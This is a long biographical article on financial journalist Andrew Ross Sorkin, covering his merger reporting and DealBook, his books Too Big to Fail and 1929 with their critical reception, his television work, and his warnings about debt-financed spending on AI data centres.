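# Andrew Ross Sorkin: DealBook, Too Big to Fail, 1929 and his coverage of AI

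## From student intern to founder of DealBook, 1995 to 2008

Andrew Ross Sorkin (born 1977) is an American financial journalist who writes a column for The New York Times and co-anchors *Squawk Box*, the weekday morning business programme on the cable channel CNBC. He founded DealBook, a financial newsletter, at the Times in October 2001 and is its editor at large. DealBook later added a website, a column and a yearly conference, the DealBook Summit. His books are *Too Big to Fail* (2009) and *1929* (2025), both about financial crises, and he co-created the television drama *Billions*.

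Sorkin came to journalism through advertising. At 15 he founded a magazine at his high school in Scarsdale, New York, in which teenagers wrote about professional sports. Advertisers paid $900 to $1,200 for a full page, and he was more interested in selling ads than in producing the articles. The magazine had failed by the time he was 18. In a podcast interview, Acquired's *The Insane Productivity of Andrew Ross Sorkin* (2025), he blamed rookie errors: sending routine mail by Federal Express to look professional, and badly misjudging the cost of colour printing. To hold his own at advertising agencies, he had studied the work of Stuart Elliott, the Times's advertising columnist, and he kept telephoning Elliott until Elliott took him to lunch.

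That lunch got him into the newsroom in 1995, while he was still at school. He came in every day on a visitor's pass and did the photocopying and stapling. Then an editor overheard him talking about the internet, took him for a college graduate (he was wearing a suit and tie) and assigned him an article explaining the noise that modems make. He recalled in Leaders' *Telling The Story Of Money* that he had expected to spend one summer at the paper and then go on to business or law school. But he kept writing while at Cornell University and had 71 articles in the Times before he graduated in 1999. He wrote some of them from London, where he studied for part of his third year. His classes there ended in mid-afternoon, when it was still morning in New York, so he had most of the paper's working day to report.

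The Times hired him full time in 1999 and sent him back to London to cover European mergers and acquisitions at the top of a boom. He led the paper's coverage of the largest takeover in history, the British telephone company Vodafone's hostile $183 billion bid for its German rival Mannesmann. In 2000 he became chief mergers and acquisitions reporter in New York.

### How a merger reporter works

Companies keep a merger secret until both boards have approved it, but executives and directors on both sides have to know about it, as do the bankers who value the companies, the lawyers who draft the contract, the accountants, and the public relations staff who write the press release. Rival bidders may know most of the details too. The information is valuable because a buyer normally pays more than the market price, so the target's shares tend to jump when the news comes out.

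Sorkin assumes that his sources have their own reasons for talking. On Acquired, he recalled an 11-member board on which ten directors wanted a deal and the eleventh wanted it made public, hoping shareholders would revolt. He has also known chief executives who leaked a plan so that a favorable market reaction would pressure a reluctant board into accepting it. A bidder who has lost an auction has nothing left to protect, and neither does a banker who spent ten years courting a client and then lost the business to Goldman Sachs. Many stories start with somebody quite junior. Few start with an unsolicited call. Usually the reporter is calling around about something else, and a source who is having a bad day lets something slip.

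After getting a tip, Sorkin wants the same facts from two, three or four people, or from a document. He starts with lower-ranking people and works up, because a chief executive asked to confirm a bare rumour will probably tell him nothing. He tries to learn where the meetings are, when the companies plan to announce the deal, and what the price is. Once he has 80 or 90 percent of the story, he calls the company, which by then usually prefers to have some influence over an article that will run anyway.

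This procedure is a decent test of whether a deal is real, but it does much less to address the leaker's motive. The dissenting director in Sorkin's example told the truth, and an accurate story served his purpose.

Sorkin and Norris (2001), in *H-P buys Compaq Computer*, show the detail that the method yields. Citing executives close to the talks, they reported that Hewlett-Packard would give about 0.63 of a share for each share of Compaq. Hewlett-Packard had last closed at $23.21, so Compaq holders would receive stock worth $14.62 for each share that had closed at $12.35, a premium of 18 percent. Investors disliked the deal and both stocks fell, so anyone who had bought Compaq on an early tip would have lost money. Computerworld's *Hewlett-Packard Compaq merger* (2001) credits both the Times and The Wall Street Journal with reporting the deal before the companies confirmed it, though the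 story is often listed among Sorkin's scoops.

The sale of IBM's personal computer business is a better example of what a scoop can do. On Friday, 3 December 2004, Sorkin and his colleague Steve Lohr reported that IBM, whose first PC in 1981 had brought the machines into ordinary offices and homes, had put the business up for sale. Daring Fireball's *IBM Said to Put Its PC Business on the Market* (2004) reproduces the passage, which cites "people close to the negotiations". The Irish Times' *IBM puts its PC business up for sale* relayed the report the same day, giving a price between $1 billion and $2 billion and saying that IBM was in talks with Lenovo, China's largest PC maker, and at least one other company. Earlier reports had already said that Lenovo was setting up a joint venture with IBM.

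Lenovo had trading in its shares suspended in Hong Kong on the Monday and signed the deal on the Tuesday. According to Lenovo's notice to shareholders, *Very Substantial Acquisition Relating to the Personal Computer Business of IBM* (2004), the price was $1.25 billion, of which $650 million was cash and the rest Lenovo stock. Sorkin and Lohr had named the right buyer, and the price fell within the range they had reported.

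Readers of the Times knew about the sale four days before the signing. The early news was worth a modest amount to IBM shareholders. The stock rose $1.32, or 1.4 percent, that Friday, according to the Associated Press article *IBM to sell off its PC business*. Personal computers brought in about a tenth of IBM's sales and, by Morgan Stanley's estimate, less than 1 percent of its earnings per share. The sale probably mattered more to the workers who were about to change employers and to the companies that bought or competed with IBM's machines.

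Deal reporters defend their trade in roughly this way. *Big deal?*, a piece from the Financial Times's markets blog, FT Alphaville, also appeals to fairness. It argues that if a rumour is going around, somebody is already trading on it, and that an accurate story protects the investor who would otherwise sell too cheaply to an insider. But it describes being first as a private competition among a few dozen specialists, whose bylines hardly anyone else notices.

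The defence also depends on the story being accurate, and merger stories often are not. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura found that after press reports of a rumoured merger, the supposed target's share price first rose too far and then partly fell back. Roush (2014), in *Rumors, accuracy and the M&A beat*, reported that only 167 of the 501 rumours they collected from 2000 to 2011 led to an official offer within a year. Stories were more likely to be accurate if they named a price and possible bidders, or if the reporter was experienced and knew the industry. Stories about famous companies were less likely to be accurate. The IBM report was about a famous company, but it also named a price and a bidder.

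Journalists value such scoops highly. Sorkin, Lohr and three colleagues shared the 2005 Gerald Loeb Award for deadline writing, a leading American prize for business journalism, for "End of an Era", the Times's coverage of the IBM sale. A critic in the Columbia Journalism Review argues that if scoops about deals advance reporters' careers, the business press comes to like deals for their own sake, including the many that turn out to be bad for the companies involved.

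### DealBook

When Sorkin returned from London, he thought the job would get easier because New York was the Times's home town. But the bankers and lawyers on his beat told him that they read the front page of the Times, and perhaps the sports section, at home and took The Wall Street Journal to work, so even when he broke a business story, the people it concerned were reading about it elsewhere.

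Sorkin decided to reach them by email. He already spent much of each day searching the internet for deal news, as did everyone he covered. DealBook collected that news in one free email every morning. It linked to the Times's own stories, to company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US markets regulator), and to competitors such as the Journal and the Financial Times. When the French company Alcatel was buying Lucent, a New Jersey maker of telephone equipment, DealBook translated passages from Le Monde and linked to a local newspaper in Trenton. Sending readers to a rival went strongly against newspaper custom in 2001, and Sorkin remembers some discomfort in the newsroom.

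The timing was poor because the dot-com bust had just made online ventures less appealing. Sorkin says he promised the Times that DealBook would make money from its first day, and that it did, with the clothier Brooks Brothers as its first advertiser. On a Hoover Institution podcast (2026), he recalled that the paper had expected perhaps 30,000 readers and that DealBook had about 80,000 within about three months. These are his own recollections after more than twenty years, and he hedged the second figure. He now puts the readership at over a million.

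The first readers were merger bankers, lawyers and accountants, followed by chief executives, board members and corporate strategy departments. Sorkin had started the newsletter to reach his sources, and many of its readers were people he wrote about. Because they could reply to it, the newsletter also became one of the ways they contacted him, years before social media made that common. Some told him what he had got wrong about a transaction they were working on, and others sent him the slides for a deal that was still two days away.

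In March 2006 the Times added a DealBook website, which carried updated news and original analysis through the day. The morning email could only round up overnight news, but on the site Sorkin and his colleagues could publish when news broke, and by then they had to. FT Alphaville, which dates its own start to about the same year, describes how the internet had ended the understanding that nothing a source told a newspaper reporter would appear before the next morning. The DealBook site won a Webby, an award for websites, as best business blog in 2007.

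Sorkin summarised this history on 8 October 2026, in a note to readers for the newsletter's 25th anniversary. *Sorkin looks back at DealBook's founding as it turns 25* (Roush, 2026) reprints part of it. About a week after the launch, Sorkin writes, an assistant to the head of one of America's largest companies called to ask whether he could fax DealBook to her boss every morning. On Acquired he had said that several offices asked for this, and that he would explain, without much success, that a fax has no links to click. He writes in the note that DealBook may have looked like a newsletter about deals, but it was always telling a bigger story, "about money, but really about power and the people behind that power". This became especially true, he adds, after the financial crisis, when the readership spread to Congress, the White House and the regulators.

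The claim is partly true, but "always" is an exaggeration. In the interviews, Sorkin describes the early DealBook as a service for dealmakers that shifted its focus after 2008 to where business meets policy. The best evidence for the claim from before the crisis is in his columns.

### The columns on taxes

Sorkin takes sides in his columns, although the anniversary note also says that DealBook has tried to report frankly "without taking sides". Two of his longest-running targets were tax rules that favoured the people he covered.

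One was carried interest, the share of a private equity fund's profit that its managers keep, typically a fifth. Such a fund buys companies with its clients' money and sells them later. US tax law treats the managers' share as a capital gain, as if they had invested the money themselves. In 2007 the top federal rate was 15 percent on long-term capital gains and 35 percent on wages. If a fund made $100 million and its managers kept $20 million, they would owe $3 million in tax, rather than the $7 million they would owe if the law counted their share as pay.

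In a March 2007 column, Sorkin called this treatment a "charade". Managers argue that they may work on a fund for years and earn no carried interest if it does badly, which makes them more like a business founder, who pays the lower rate when selling the company, than a salaried employee. But a founder usually owns what he sells, while most of the money at risk in a fund belongs to its clients. Sorkin was among the first journalists to criticize the rule, and he returned to it in at least half a dozen articles. In June 2007, while Congress was considering whether to end the tax break, he also reported on it for the Times's front page. Anyone who had read his March column would have known which outcome he preferred. Congress kept the lower rate, but in 2017 it required managers to hold an investment for three years instead of one to qualify.

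The other target was the corporate inversion, in which an American company merges with a smaller foreign one and moves its legal home, for tax purposes, to that company's country. Its offices and managers can stay where they are. At the 2014 federal rate of 35 percent, a company that earned $100 million in the United States would owe $35 million. If it inverted into a country with a 12.5 percent rate, its new foreign parent could lend money to the American business and collect $40 million a year in interest. The interest is deductible, so the American tax would fall to $21 million. The parent would owe $5 million on the interest it received, for a total of $26 million.

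Sorkin wrote a series of columns against these deals in 2014 and called on the government to stop them. He also called the Wall Street banks that advised on them "corporate co-conspirators". Those were sharp words coming from him, because merger bankers had been DealBook's first audience and were still the kind of people who gave him stories.

On 22 September 2014 the Treasury announced new rules on inversions. Existing law already treated the merged company as American if the old American shareholders ended up with 80 percent or more of it, but companies had found ways to get under that line, for instance by paying large dividends before the merger to make the American side look smaller. The new rules blocked several of these methods and made it harder for an inverted company to use profits that its foreign subsidiaries had kept out of reach of American tax. The order of events does not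 support crediting Sorkin's column with the change. Jacob Lew, the Treasury secretary, had asked Congress for a law against inversions in July, and President Obama was attacking them in speeches the same month. There is no evidence that either man was responding to Sorkin.

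## The financial crisis, Too Big to Fail and television, 2008 to 2023

In September 2008 the American financial system came close to collapse. Banks had spent years lending to home buyers who were unlikely to repay, then bundling the loans into securities that they sold to investors and to one another. They did this mostly with borrowed money. By Sorkin's figures, Wall Street firms had $32 of debt for every dollar of their own capital, so a fall of about 3 percent in the value of what they owned would wipe out that capital. When house prices dropped, lenders stopped trusting the weaker firms. The government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lehman Brothers, the country's fourth-largest investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and a day later the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The Treasury then asked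 Congress for $700 billion to bail out the banks. A firm is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels it has to rescue it. Lehman's managers had expected a rescue, and the panic after the government let the bank fail was a large part of the reason it rescued other firms.

### The book

Sorkin was covering these events for the Times. On 23 September, eight days after the bankruptcy, he was taking a three-page book proposal to New York publishers, and Viking bought it for a reported $700,000. Those details come from Gabriel Sherman's profile in New York magazine, whose opening appears in RealClearMarkets' *Why Andrew Ross Sorkin Is Revered* (2009). Several better-known business writers were racing to sell books on the same subject, so he worked fast. The 624-page *Too Big to Fail* came out on 20 October 2009.

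*Too Big to Fail* runs from March 2008, when JPMorgan Chase bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, to the government's bailout that autumn. It begins with a cast list of nearly 160 names. About 100 of them worked at financial firms, including 20 at Lehman, and most of the rest were lawyers, regulators or Treasury officials. The leading figures are Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman; Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan; Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary; Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Timothy Geithner, who headed its New York branch. Sorkin said in an interview for aiCIO's *Wall Street's Confidant* that part of the idea was to show that 40 to 50 people, all connected in one way or another, were making most of the decisions.

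He tells the story in scenes, with dialogue and often with what people were thinking. He and his team interviewed more than 200 people for about 500 hours, and he also drew on emails and call logs. According to Euromoney's *Loose lips*, the interviews were off the record in the loose sense that he could use what people told him without naming them. One chief executive brought his own notes from the Lehman weekend. Sorkin told Marketplace (2009) that they were better than any reporter's, and that the man had taken them because he knew he was watching history.

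Sorkin worked much as he did when reporting on a merger, piecing together most of a scene before he called reluctant sources, some of whom were worried about lawsuits. On the Hoover Institution podcast, he said that some people talked because they cared about getting the history right, some because they wanted to rewrite it or hurt a rival, and others only because so many people had already talked.

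Comparing accounts is a good way to check what somebody said in a crowded meeting, but it can't confirm a private thought. In *Wall Street's Near-Death Experience* (2009), Vanity Fair's extract from *Too Big to Fail*, Geithner goes for a run at dawn after the AIG rescue, sees ferries full of office workers and reflects that saving the financial industry is really about "protecting ordinary people with ordinary jobs". Whoever passed this on to Sorkin, only Geithner could know what he had been thinking, and by the time the book appeared Geithner was Treasury secretary and still defending the bailouts.

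### The weekend nobody bought Lehman

At six in the evening on Friday, 12 September, the heads of the big Wall Street banks gathered at the New York Fed. The Independent's *Crash of a titan* explains that officials had in mind a precedent from ten years earlier, when Wall Street's chief executives sat in the Fed's conference room and worked out a joint rescue of a hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management. Fuld had been one of those executives, but he was not invited this time.

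Sorkin opens the book the next morning in Dimon's kitchen. On a 7:30 call, Dimon told two dozen of his managers to prepare for Lehman to file for bankruptcy, then Merrill Lynch, AIG, Morgan Stanley and possibly Goldman Sachs. Sorkin also reports that JPMorgan had decided to ask Lehman for more collateral (assets a lender can keep if the borrower defaults) and that Dimon wanted to be sure it held enough from Merrill too. Dimon was at the Fed that weekend to help save Lehman, while his own bank was protecting itself by demanding assets that Lehman needed to stay in business. Other bankers in the room were probably in a similar position.

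By Sunday morning, the British bank Barclays had a proposed deal to buy Lehman. At about 9:45, according to CNNMoney, Paulson told Lehman's president that Britain's financial regulator had turned it down. In the book, Paulson mutters that the British have "grin-fucked us", a line The Economist picked out in its review, *Book of revelations* (2009). That night Ruth Porat, a Morgan Stanley banker, learned that AIG was also in trouble. In a passage Econlib quotes, she asks how they could have spent 48 hours on the wrong thing. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday.

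Probably no one could have got this material without access. But Paulson's outburst is evidence of how the refusal felt in New York, and it doesn't settle whether London was right to refuse or how much Barclays wanted the deal. CNNMoney (2008) reported a suspicion that Barclays had not tried very hard for approval, because it might be able to buy the parts it wanted more cheaply later. Barclays made none of the officials involved available to comment.

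Most of the people in the building that weekend also didn't know some of what mattered. A New York Fed planning draft proposed limiting how much it would lend to the group of banks, while hiding from them that it was willing to lend. If officials followed the draft, the bankers negotiated without knowing that public money was available, and they could not have told Sorkin about it from what they saw in the room.

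Ivry, Harper and Pittman (2009), writing for Bloomberg, gave a less kind account of the same people, concluding that the bankers were too busy saving themselves to see the larger threat. Part of their evidence came from a participant, John Thain, who sold Merrill Lynch to Bank of America that weekend. He told them that the chief executives talked about how to stop the next firm from failing, when they should have talked much more about what a Lehman bankruptcy would do to the markets.

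### Praise, and the charge of access journalism

*Too Big to Fail* won the 2010 Gerald Loeb Award for best business book and spent more than six months on the Times bestseller list, according to Advertising Week. It was also shortlisted in 2010 for the Samuel Johnson Prize, a British award for non-fiction, and for the Financial Times business book award, which Goldman Sachs co-sponsored. John Gapper of the Financial Times compared it to *Barbarians at the Gate*, the classic 1990 account of a corporate takeover. Central Banking's *Review of Too Big To Fail* recommended it to central bankers as a source on how bankers behave under stress. Econlib's reviewer could not put it down, but he thought Sorkin was weak on economics. For example, the book credits Alan Greenspan with expertise in fiscal policy, though he had run monetary policy as head of the Federal Reserve.

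Business Ethics (2009) praised the book's color and detail but found that Sorkin put little effort into explaining how the financial system had reached the brink of collapse.

Dean Starkman made the fullest case against *Too Big to Fail* in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Price of Admission* (2010). He said the book's facts had held up and called it an extraordinary work of reportage. He also disclosed that Sorkin had helped set up the section of the magazine that Starkman ran, and that Goldman had given it $25,000. He objected to the book's access journalism, meaning reporting that depends on the cooperation of powerful sources. In his view, a reporter who asks executives and officials about the last months before the crash will get a story about their efforts to save the system. To explain why the system needed saving, the reporter needs other sources, such as lawsuits, company filings,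 whistleblowers and investors who had bet against the banks. Starkman argued that those sources had been right about the crisis and that Sorkin's were part of the problem.

His first example is a scene in which Paulson tells Fuld he is worried about how much the investment banks are borrowing. Sorkin does not mention that Goldman, when Paulson ran it, had lobbied in 2004 for the looser capital rules that let them borrow so much. The book also leaves out Lehman's part in predatory lending, which the Times itself had exposed in 2000. And it omits an October 2008 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Fuld and his team had grossly misrepresented Lehman's finances in the weeks before it failed. Without that finding, it is hard to explain why nobody bought Lehman.

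Starkman goes too far when he writes that a Martian reading the book would have no inkling that these people were cleaning up their own mess. In the prologue, Sorkin describes the cheap money, the mortgages granted without documents and the $53 billion that people in finance earned in 2007, and he concludes that the banks had created a risk to the entire financial system. But he spends only a few pages on this and mostly blames "Wall Street" in general. Once the story turns to named executives, they are trying to prevent a disaster, and the cast list includes no one who lost a home.

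It is harder to judge whether the book favors those who talked. Starkman thinks Fuld clearly cooperated, and notes that Sorkin describes him as driven less by greed than by a desire to preserve the firm he loved. But Fuld does not come out well. Starkman also says that by the end Fuld is the only person who doesn't know he is finished, and Naked Capitalism's *So Now We Know Why Lehman Went Under* (2009) took an extract from the book as further evidence that Fuld lost potential deals by asking too high a price.

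Paulson fares better, as a "straight-shooting Midwesterner", but Sorkin also printed things that Paulson had wanted to keep quiet. One was a meeting with Goldman's board in Moscow in June 2008, which Firsthand's *Too Big to Fail* (2009) called the book's big reveal. Another was an ethics waiver of 17 September 2008, in which government lawyers secretly released Paulson from his promise to stay out of any matter involving Goldman. The Times investigative reporters Gretchen Morgenson and Don Van Natta Jr. suggested that Sorkin had piggybacked on their work on the waiver. Bill Keller, the paper's executive editor, defended him as "a classic beat reporter".

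Sorkin responded in Gulf News' *The inside story* that he had wanted to put readers in the room and let them decide who was good or bad. He conceded that humanising people can make readers sympathise with them. He was also blunter about the bankers than he usually is in the book. He said they thought of themselves as survivors, and he was not sure they appreciated that the government had rescued them or that they had brought the system close to collapse. He was more cautious about guilt, telling aiCIO that malfeasance and horrible mistakes are different things and that he was not sure Lehman had been one big fraud.

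Sorkin has never claimed to be an adversary. "I don't come to the table with an ax to grind," he told Sherman, in a passage quoted by Talking Biz News, adding that this helped him. Dimon and John Mack, the head of Morgan Stanley, came to his book party. Sorkin said he was grateful they came, since the book showed them "warts and all", but Starkman thought it showed few of their faults. The Big Picture's *The Sorkin Wars* (2009) raised a related worry that he had little interest in writing negatively about the private equity firms Cerberus and Blackstone. That is hard to reconcile with his columns against private equity's carried interest tax break, although writing a column about a tax rule is less risky for a reporter than investigating a source.

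### The HBO film

HBO showed its film of *Too Big to Fail* on 23 May 2011. Curtis Hanson directed it from a script by Peter Gould, with William Hurt as Paulson, James Woods as Fuld and Paul Giamatti as Bernanke. Sorkin was a co-producer and appeared briefly as a reporter. The film was nominated for 11 Emmys but won none.

The 98-minute film had even less room for causes, and it revived the complaint about the book. William Black, a former bank regulator who teaches economics and law, found its treatment of Lehman's last days "astonishingly sympathetic" in *Andrew Ross Sorkin's Attempt to Make Tim Geithner a Hero* (2017). Yves Smith, who republished his post on her blog Naked Capitalism, wrote that the book and film had been crucial in supporting the official story that heroic regulators saved the economy. But the film ends more sourly than that. Paulson's spokeswoman complains that the banks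 can dictate terms to the government without accepting any blame, and the closing text reports that Wall Street pay had risen to $135 billion by 2010.

### Squawk Box

Two months after the film, in July 2011, Sorkin became a co-anchor of *Squawk Box*, which CNBC has broadcast since 1995. The programme runs from six to nine on weekday mornings, New York time, and ends half an hour before the stock market opens, so many of its viewers are deciding what to buy or sell that day. Sorkin had often been a guest host. When Carl Quintanilla moved to another CNBC show, the network offered Sorkin the seat beside Joe Kernen and Becky Quick, and he recalls replying, "are you crazy?" He kept his jobs at the Times. On air he discusses the morning's news with his co-hosts and interviews executives, investors and officials, including, in recent years, the heads of AI companies.

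Sorkin had already written about what live business television could do to a bank. In the first chapter of Too Big to Fail, Fuld sits in his office on the Monday after Bear Stearns's collapse and hears Kernen describe Lehman as "ground zero". A caption on the screen reads "Who Is Next?" Within an hour of the market opening, Lehman's shares are down 48 percent. An investment bank borrows much of its money overnight, so it will fail if enough lenders believe it is about to. Mack thought CNBC was repeating rumours about Morgan Stanley uncritically, and he was so angry that he complained to the head of General Electric, which then owned the channel. Goldman's chief executive turned off his television in protest.

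These men had an obvious interest in quieter coverage, and Kernen was right to ask about Lehman. Sorkin told Big Think that he thought television had covered the crisis quite well. Still, a live show leaves no time for the cross-checking he does as a reporter. An anchor has to respond to a guest's claim within seconds, while investors trade on it. He can press a chief executive in public, which is valuable, but he also needs that executive to come back. The show also rewards strong opinions expressed quickly.

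On 24 June 2013, Sorkin complained that the United States had "screwed this up" by letting Edward Snowden reach Russia, Raw Story (2013) reported. Snowden, a contractor who had leaked documents about secret surveillance by the National Security Agency, had just flown there from Hong Kong and was seeking asylum in Ecuador. "I would arrest him," Sorkin went on, "and now I'd almost arrest Glenn Greenwald", who had reported on the documents for The Guardian. Sorkin said Greenwald seemed to want to help Snowden get to Ecuador.

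Greenwald asked Sorkin on Twitter whether he had advocated arresting him. Sorkin replied the same day that he was not saying any journalist should be arrested, which, as iMediaEthics (2013) noted, amounted to denying what he had said. He apologised on Tuesday's programme. "I put my foot in my mouth, and I'm sorry about this," he said, according to Adweek's transcript, adding that he had veered into hyperbole and that he believed in the First Amendment and in investigative journalism such as the surveillance reports. Greenwald accepted the apology, but a writer at Common Dreams (2013) did not accept hyperbole as an explanation. The remark about arrest was odd from a reporter who had built his career on confidential information, even if a leaked merger matters much less than a leaked intelligence programme.

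### Billions

Sorkin next created a fictional series, *Billions*, with the screenwriters Brian Koppelman and David Levien. It began on the cable channel Showtime on 17 January 2016. Giamatti plays Chuck Rhoades, the federal prosecutor for Manhattan, who is trying to convict a hedge fund billionaire, Bobby Axelrod, played by Damian Lewis. The writers based Rhoades loosely on Preet Bharara, who held that office when the series began and was known for prosecuting financial crime.

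Sorkin is credited as co-creator and executive producer, and TBTF Productions, whose name contains the initials of his book, was among the producers for the first two seasons. Koppelman and Levien, who had written the poker film *Rounders*, ran the writing and production from week to week as showrunners. The credits do not show which characters or plots began with Sorkin. The series ran for seven seasons and 84 episodes, ending on 27 October 2023.

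## The book 1929 and the argument about an AI bubble, 2025 to 2026

Viking published *1929*, Sorkin's second book about a financial crash, on 14 October 2025. He spent eight years on it and says he had no parallel with the present in mind when he began. Its story runs from 1 February 1929, seven months before share prices peaked, to 21 June 1933, a few days after President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities.

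### Bankers, diaries and dominoes

The leading character is Charles Mitchell, who ran National City Bank, then the largest in the country and a forerunner of Citibank. Mitchell lent people money to buy shares and thought a bank should sell stock the way a shop sells neckties. Thomas Lamont of J.P. Morgan is the other main banker. William Durant organised pools of rich investors who pushed up a share's price and then sold to latecomers. Jesse Livermore made about $100 million by betting that prices would fall. Sorkin compares John Raskob, a General Motors executive, to Elon Musk. Raskob built the Empire State Building, told Americans that everybody ought to be rich and, starting months before the crash, secretly paid journalists to damage President Herbert Hoover's reputation.

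Much of the new material comes from unpublished papers. Sorkin told the political scientist Ian Bremmer, on GZERO World's *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* (2025), that he had found diaries and memos in which Federal Reserve officials worried that speculation was out of control. They did little about it. He explained why to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Andrew Ross Sorkin on Market Bubbles, Banking Rules, and the Real Lessons of 1929*. The Fed had raised interest rates in 1920 and been blamed for the slump that followed. By 1929 its officials had almost convinced themselves that raising rates enough to stop the speculation would also bring down the economy.

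Other letters concern Glass-Steagall. Sorkin followed up a paper by the economist Alex Tabarrok and concluded that the Rockefeller camp, which controlled Chase bank, had written parts of the law to hurt J.P. Morgan, though people often remember it as a clean reform. Senator Carter Glass, whose name is on the law, was friendly to Morgan. Sorkin also doubts that the law would have prevented the 2008 crisis, because it would not have covered Bear Stearns or Lehman Brothers.

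Sorkin calls the crash the first domino. The market fell by about half between September and 13 November 1929, yet he was surprised to find that it ended the year down only 17 or 18 percent. The first figure is measured from the September peak and the second from the start of the year, so comparing them exaggerates the rebound. Measured from the peak, the Dow Jones index ended the year down about 35 percent. A fall like that need not cause a depression. *Dizzy times*, a review published by the Lowy Institute, points out that the Dow dropped 23 percent on a single day in October 1987 and no recession followed.

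Sorkin puts most of the blame for the Depression on decisions made after the crash. The Fed could have flooded the banks with money, but the gold standard made that harder, and the Fed mostly held back. Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley tariffs in 1930 to keep a campaign promise to farmers, and he tried to talk the public into feeling confident. Bank customers had no federal deposit insurance, and by 1933 about 9,000 banks had failed. After losing the 1932 election, Hoover secretly asked Roosevelt to help him rescue the banks, but Roosevelt wanted a fresh start and refused.

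### The reviews

*1929* reached number two on the Times bestseller list. Loungani (2026), writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, thought it worked admirably as a story but was weaker at drawing lessons. James Dorn of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, admired the research but complained that Sorkin had emphasised human folly over monetary policy, particularly the shrinking money supply. Sorkin does discuss the Fed's failure to act in interviews, though he is more interested in why its officials were afraid.

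Zachary Carter, who reviewed the book for Sorkin's newspaper in October 2025, was much harsher. He found its defence of the bankers half-hearted and took that weakness as evidence against the system Sorkin admires, since ordinary investors lost everything while the men at the top committed fraud. Sorkin is reluctant to condemn Mitchell. When Bremmer asked him who the predators were, Sorkin said it was still an open question whether Mitchell was one, partly because most people who lost money in 1929 blamed themselves at first.

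*1929* is probably sympathetic to bankers because Sorkin again tells the story from the top, and because bankers and officials left more papers than the people who bought shares on credit. Critics had blamed access journalism for the same sympathy in *Too Big to Fail*, but that can't explain it in *1929*, because Mitchell and Lamont were long dead and Sorkin couldn't interview them.

Jacob Weisberg objected in *The New York Review of Books* in March 2026 that Sorkin's scene-by-scene method works less well when nobody is left to interview. A diary is better evidence of its writer's private thoughts than the interviews behind *Too Big to Fail* were, but if only one person in the room kept a diary, the historian must rely on that person's version of the meeting.

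### What borrowed money does

Sorkin concludes from both books that leverage, or investing with borrowed money, turns a fall in prices into a crisis. He told Bremmer that every financial crisis is "a function of leverage". In CBS News' *Andrew Ross Sorkin on worrying similarities*, he explained that a customer in the 1920s could buy shares with as little as 10 percent down and borrow the rest.

Suppose two people each buy a $100 share. One pays the full price. The other puts in $10 and borrows $90. Leaving out interest and fees, this is what each would have after selling the share and repaying any loan:

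| Share price | Paid in full | $10 down, $90 borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | $110, a 10% gain | $20, a 100% gain |
| $90 | $90, a 10% loss | nothing, a 100% loss |
| $50 | $50, a 50% loss | a debt of $40 |

After a 10 percent fall, the first buyer still owns a $90 share and can wait for the price to recover. The second has lost everything and probably can't wait, because the lender demands more cash as the price drops (a margin call) and sells the share if the borrower has none. When this happens to thousands of borrowers, the forced sales push prices down further and set off more margin calls. Some people in 1929 had to sell or mortgage their homes, and when share prices recovered for a while, they had no money left to buy back in.

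This convincingly explains why a fall that others could wait out ruined people who had borrowed. It explains less about the Depression, which by Sorkin's own account took three more years of bad policy.

### Were the speculators right?

On 30 October 2025, Cowen asked Sorkin whether 1929 prices had been a bubble at all, given how the American economy later performed. He estimated that someone who bought at the peak and held until 1959 would have earned about 6 percent a year after inflation, which is close to the normal return on shares. He argued that the speculators were roughly right about the future and that the people who panicked were wrong. He made the same argument about American house prices before 2008.

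Sorkin conceded the point for an investor with 30 years to wait, but said the buyers of 1929 looked wrong over a decade or less. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading technology stock of the day, fell from several hundred dollars to about $3, even though radio did change the world. He also admitted that people who sell early can look foolish. Charles Merrill, the founder of Merrill Lynch, told people in 1928 to get out of the market, which then rose about 90 percent before the crash.

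Sorkin said he felt he might be losing the debate, then gave his best answer, which was that people sold in 1929 because they had borrowed ten times their own money and the lender wanted it back, not because they had lost faith in America. A price that is right in the long run doesn't help an owner who has to sell next month. Cowen replied that the whole economy's debts, at perhaps 165 percent of national income, were not extreme, though he didn't much trust the figure.

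Both can be right, because Cowen was judging the price and Sorkin was asking who could afford to hold on. Cowen's argument is also about the market as a whole, and an investor who correctly bet on radio but put everything into its leading company would have done terribly.

### From radio to data centres

Sorkin began applying these ideas to AI in interviews around the book's publication. On 12 October 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that a crash would come, but he could not say when or how bad it would be. He found it hard to say that the market was not in "a bubble of some sort", but he also said he did not know whether this was a remarkable boom or a market where everything was overpriced. Share prices always fall eventually, so a forecast this open is almost impossible to get wrong, but his account of how the crash would happen can be tested.

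He set it out most fully the next month to David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, in WNYC Studios' *Andrew Ross Sorkin on What 1929 Teaches Us About 2025*. Technology companies were spending enormous sums on AI data centres. Google, Amazon and Meta had real profits to spend, though Meta was using nearly all of its own. Sorkin thought much of the borrowing was among the property, construction and energy companies building and powering the sites.

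Sorkin also questioned who would pay for it all. He said OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had committed $100 billion to the chipmaker Nvidia without having the money. As he described the deal, Nvidia would supply money that OpenAI would then spend on Nvidia's chips. He said most of the big AI companies' projections worked only with very aggressive assumptions, but the companies were investing anyway because they feared falling behind. He expected AI to transform the economy eventually, but the revenue might arrive too late for the people who had borrowed against it.

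The last part of the argument is about private credit. A private credit fund takes money from investors such as pension funds, typically for five or ten years, and lends it to companies. Since 2008, much American lending has moved from banks to these funds, which disclose much less about their loans and how they value them. Banks also lend to the funds, so the funds' losses could spread to banks. Sorkin told Cowen that private credit was probably his biggest concern, and Cowen shared it. But Sorkin said one reason to worry less is that investors in such a fund can't all demand their money back overnight, as depositors can in a bank run. He did not know what would set off a crisis.

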